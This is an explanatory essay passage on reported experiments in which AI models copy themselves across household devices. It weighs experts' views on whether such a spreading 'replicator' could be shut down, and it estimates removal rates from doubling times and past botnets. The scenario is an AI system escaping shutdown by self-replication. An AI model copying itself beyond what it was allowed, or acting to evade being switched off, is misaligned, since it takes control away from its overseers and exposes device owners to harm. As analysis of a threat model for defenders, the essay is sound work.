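Anthropic warned that a replicator on household devices would be challenging to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, made a stronger claim earlier in 2026. According to Futurism, he said the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

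Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was unimpressed by Anthropic's evidence. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) quotes him as saying that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He called the work an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". The experiments do leave a lot unproven. Anthropic called its network test an "upper bound on real-world success" because the test made breaking into each machine trivial, and The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the company did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. But Martin's criticism concerns how close the danger is and doesn't address how defenders would remove a population that had already spread.

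Jamieson O'Reilly's objection is more relevant to removal. According to Futurism, he told the Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be so conspicuous that defenders would almost certainly notice. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, makes a similar point and thinks criminals using AI are the more realistic near-term worry. The risk of detection is a good argument against a large model spreading through well-monitored corporate networks, but a weaker one against Anthropic's scenario, which involves smaller models on household devices that nobody monitors closely.

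Bailey disagrees with Anthropic about how new the threat is. He told Bonifacic that spreading one model over several devices is "not full propagation", because a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine. He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence by taking over work that people now do, but thinks the right response is still to patch devices, isolate them and use good passwords. On this view, defenders don't need an off switch, since they never had one for most botnets.

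The disagreement between Bailey and Anthropic is partly about speed. A population that would otherwise double every week stops growing if defenders remove each copy within about 10 days on average. They can do this machine by machine, without finding a central target or removing every copy at once. The slowness of Anthropic's replicator therefore helps defenders. But at the median country's rate of decline, Conficker infections lasted more than two years on average, about 80 times the 10-day limit. Familiar methods would work only if people applied them far faster than they did against Conficker, and internet providers' success with Mirai is the best reason to think they could.

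Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, states Anthropic's concern more carefully. Global News quotes him as saying that there may be no single place to shut down an AI worm if it runs across many devices without depending on a central service. Anthropic's network test did not meet that condition because it relied on one directing model.

Replicators may become harder to stop over time. Anthropic wrote in its post about the experiments, quoted by The Indian Express, that slow replicators would be a "bellwether" for faster ones that could get into better-protected machines. If the doubling time fell from a week to a day, defenders would have to remove each copy within about a day and a half to stop the growth, and a remnant of 50 copies would grow back to 1,000 in less than five days. Few of the organisations involved have ever acted together that quickly.
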